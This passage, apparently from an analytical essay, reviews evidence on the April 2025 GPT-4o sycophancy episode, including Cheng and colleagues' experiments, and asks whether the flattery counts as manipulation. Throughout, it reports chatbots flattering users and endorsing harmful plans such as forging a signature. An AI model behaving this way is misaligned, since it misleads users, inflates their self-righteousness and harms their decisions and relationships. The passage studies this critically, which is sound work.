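OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the model and came back to it, not whether they formed false beliefs or made worse decisions. OpenAI hasn't said which version it used as the baseline. If it was GG, the test compared two flattering models, and even a careful measurement of users' judgement would have underestimated the effect of flattery.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are a strong reason to investigate, but there is no baseline to compare them with, and they don't measure the effect of the April update, which was available for only a few days.

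The best experimental evidence about sycophancy comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. GPT-4o was one of the models, but the researchers didn't measure the April 2025 update. They used an LLM judge and three sets of material:

- For 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. The models' average rate was 48% higher.
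- For 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models endorsed the writer in 51% of cases. The human figure was zero, because the researchers had selected posts that the forum had judged against the writer.
- For 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action in 47% of cases.

For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the percentages exclude replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a side in only 885 of the 3,027 replies about advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 about harmful actions. The finding that models encouraged nearly half of the harmful plans therefore covers only the plans on which they gave a clear opinion.

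The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. Each quarrel was based on a Reddit post that the forum had condemned but GPT-4o had endorsed. One of these experiments also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people about as often as leading commercial systems do.

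The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply or chatbot, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801) | Real quarrel (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
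| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, half of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. OpenAI's testers had worried partly about GPT-4o's tone, but these results suggest that making a model less gushing would do little good if it still told people they were right.

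These effects are substantial, but they were measured against a chatbot that disapproved. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more self-righteous. The experiments also measured people's intentions just after a single conversation and didn't track whether they later reconciled.

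The choice of human baseline is also open to question. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to Meng, accepts that no single human baseline is perfect, since people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The original study compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the user's quarrel. A close friend might have taken the user's side more often or been franker.

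An outsider could not have established any of these effects by reading ChatGPT's replies in April 2025. As with the companion apps, complaints were weak evidence because people who believed the flattery had little reason to complain. An authority applying Article 5(1)(a) would have had the same difficulty showing that its harm requirement was met.

### The case against calling it manipulation

During the episode, a user on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, objected to the company's talk of improving the model's personality: "That's not refinement. That's manipulation." There are good reasons to disagree. Manipulators usually steer people toward something, whereas a sycophant goes along with what they already think. ChatGPT didn't choose the cereal cafe or persuade anyone to open it. As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI wanted users to think too highly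 of their ideas, and the flattery was so blatant that users mocked it. On this view, the model was only inaccurate in a pleasant way, and OpenAI fixed it.

The objection succeeds against the demanding intent-based definitions. Neither Noggle's 1996 definition nor Mills's fits OpenAI, because there is no sign that anyone there thought the praise was false and wanted users to believe it. The objection is less convincing against definitions that don't require anyone to intend the manipulation. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people brought their own opinions to the chatbots, but the flattering chatbots left them more confident in those opinions and more willing to return. Becoming more confident that you were right in a quarrel can harm you if you were wrong. ChatGPT's flattery also seems to have survived training and testing partly because people responded well to it, which meets Pepp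 and colleagues' condition for separating manipulation from accident. Combined with Barnhill's account of faulty beliefs that typically go against a person's interests, this evidence is enough to call much of the flattery manipulative, though not the affirmations that a user had explicitly requested.

The word "manipulation" puts OpenAI in the same category as a confidence trickster only if it also settles how much blame someone deserves. OpenAI's share of the blame depends on what its decision-makers knew when they overrode the testers, and on why they restored a version that Altman had apparently already called too sycophantic. The user on the forum could see neither of these things, but could see that ChatGPT was giving people absurd, unearned praise and could object to that without OpenAI's explanation.
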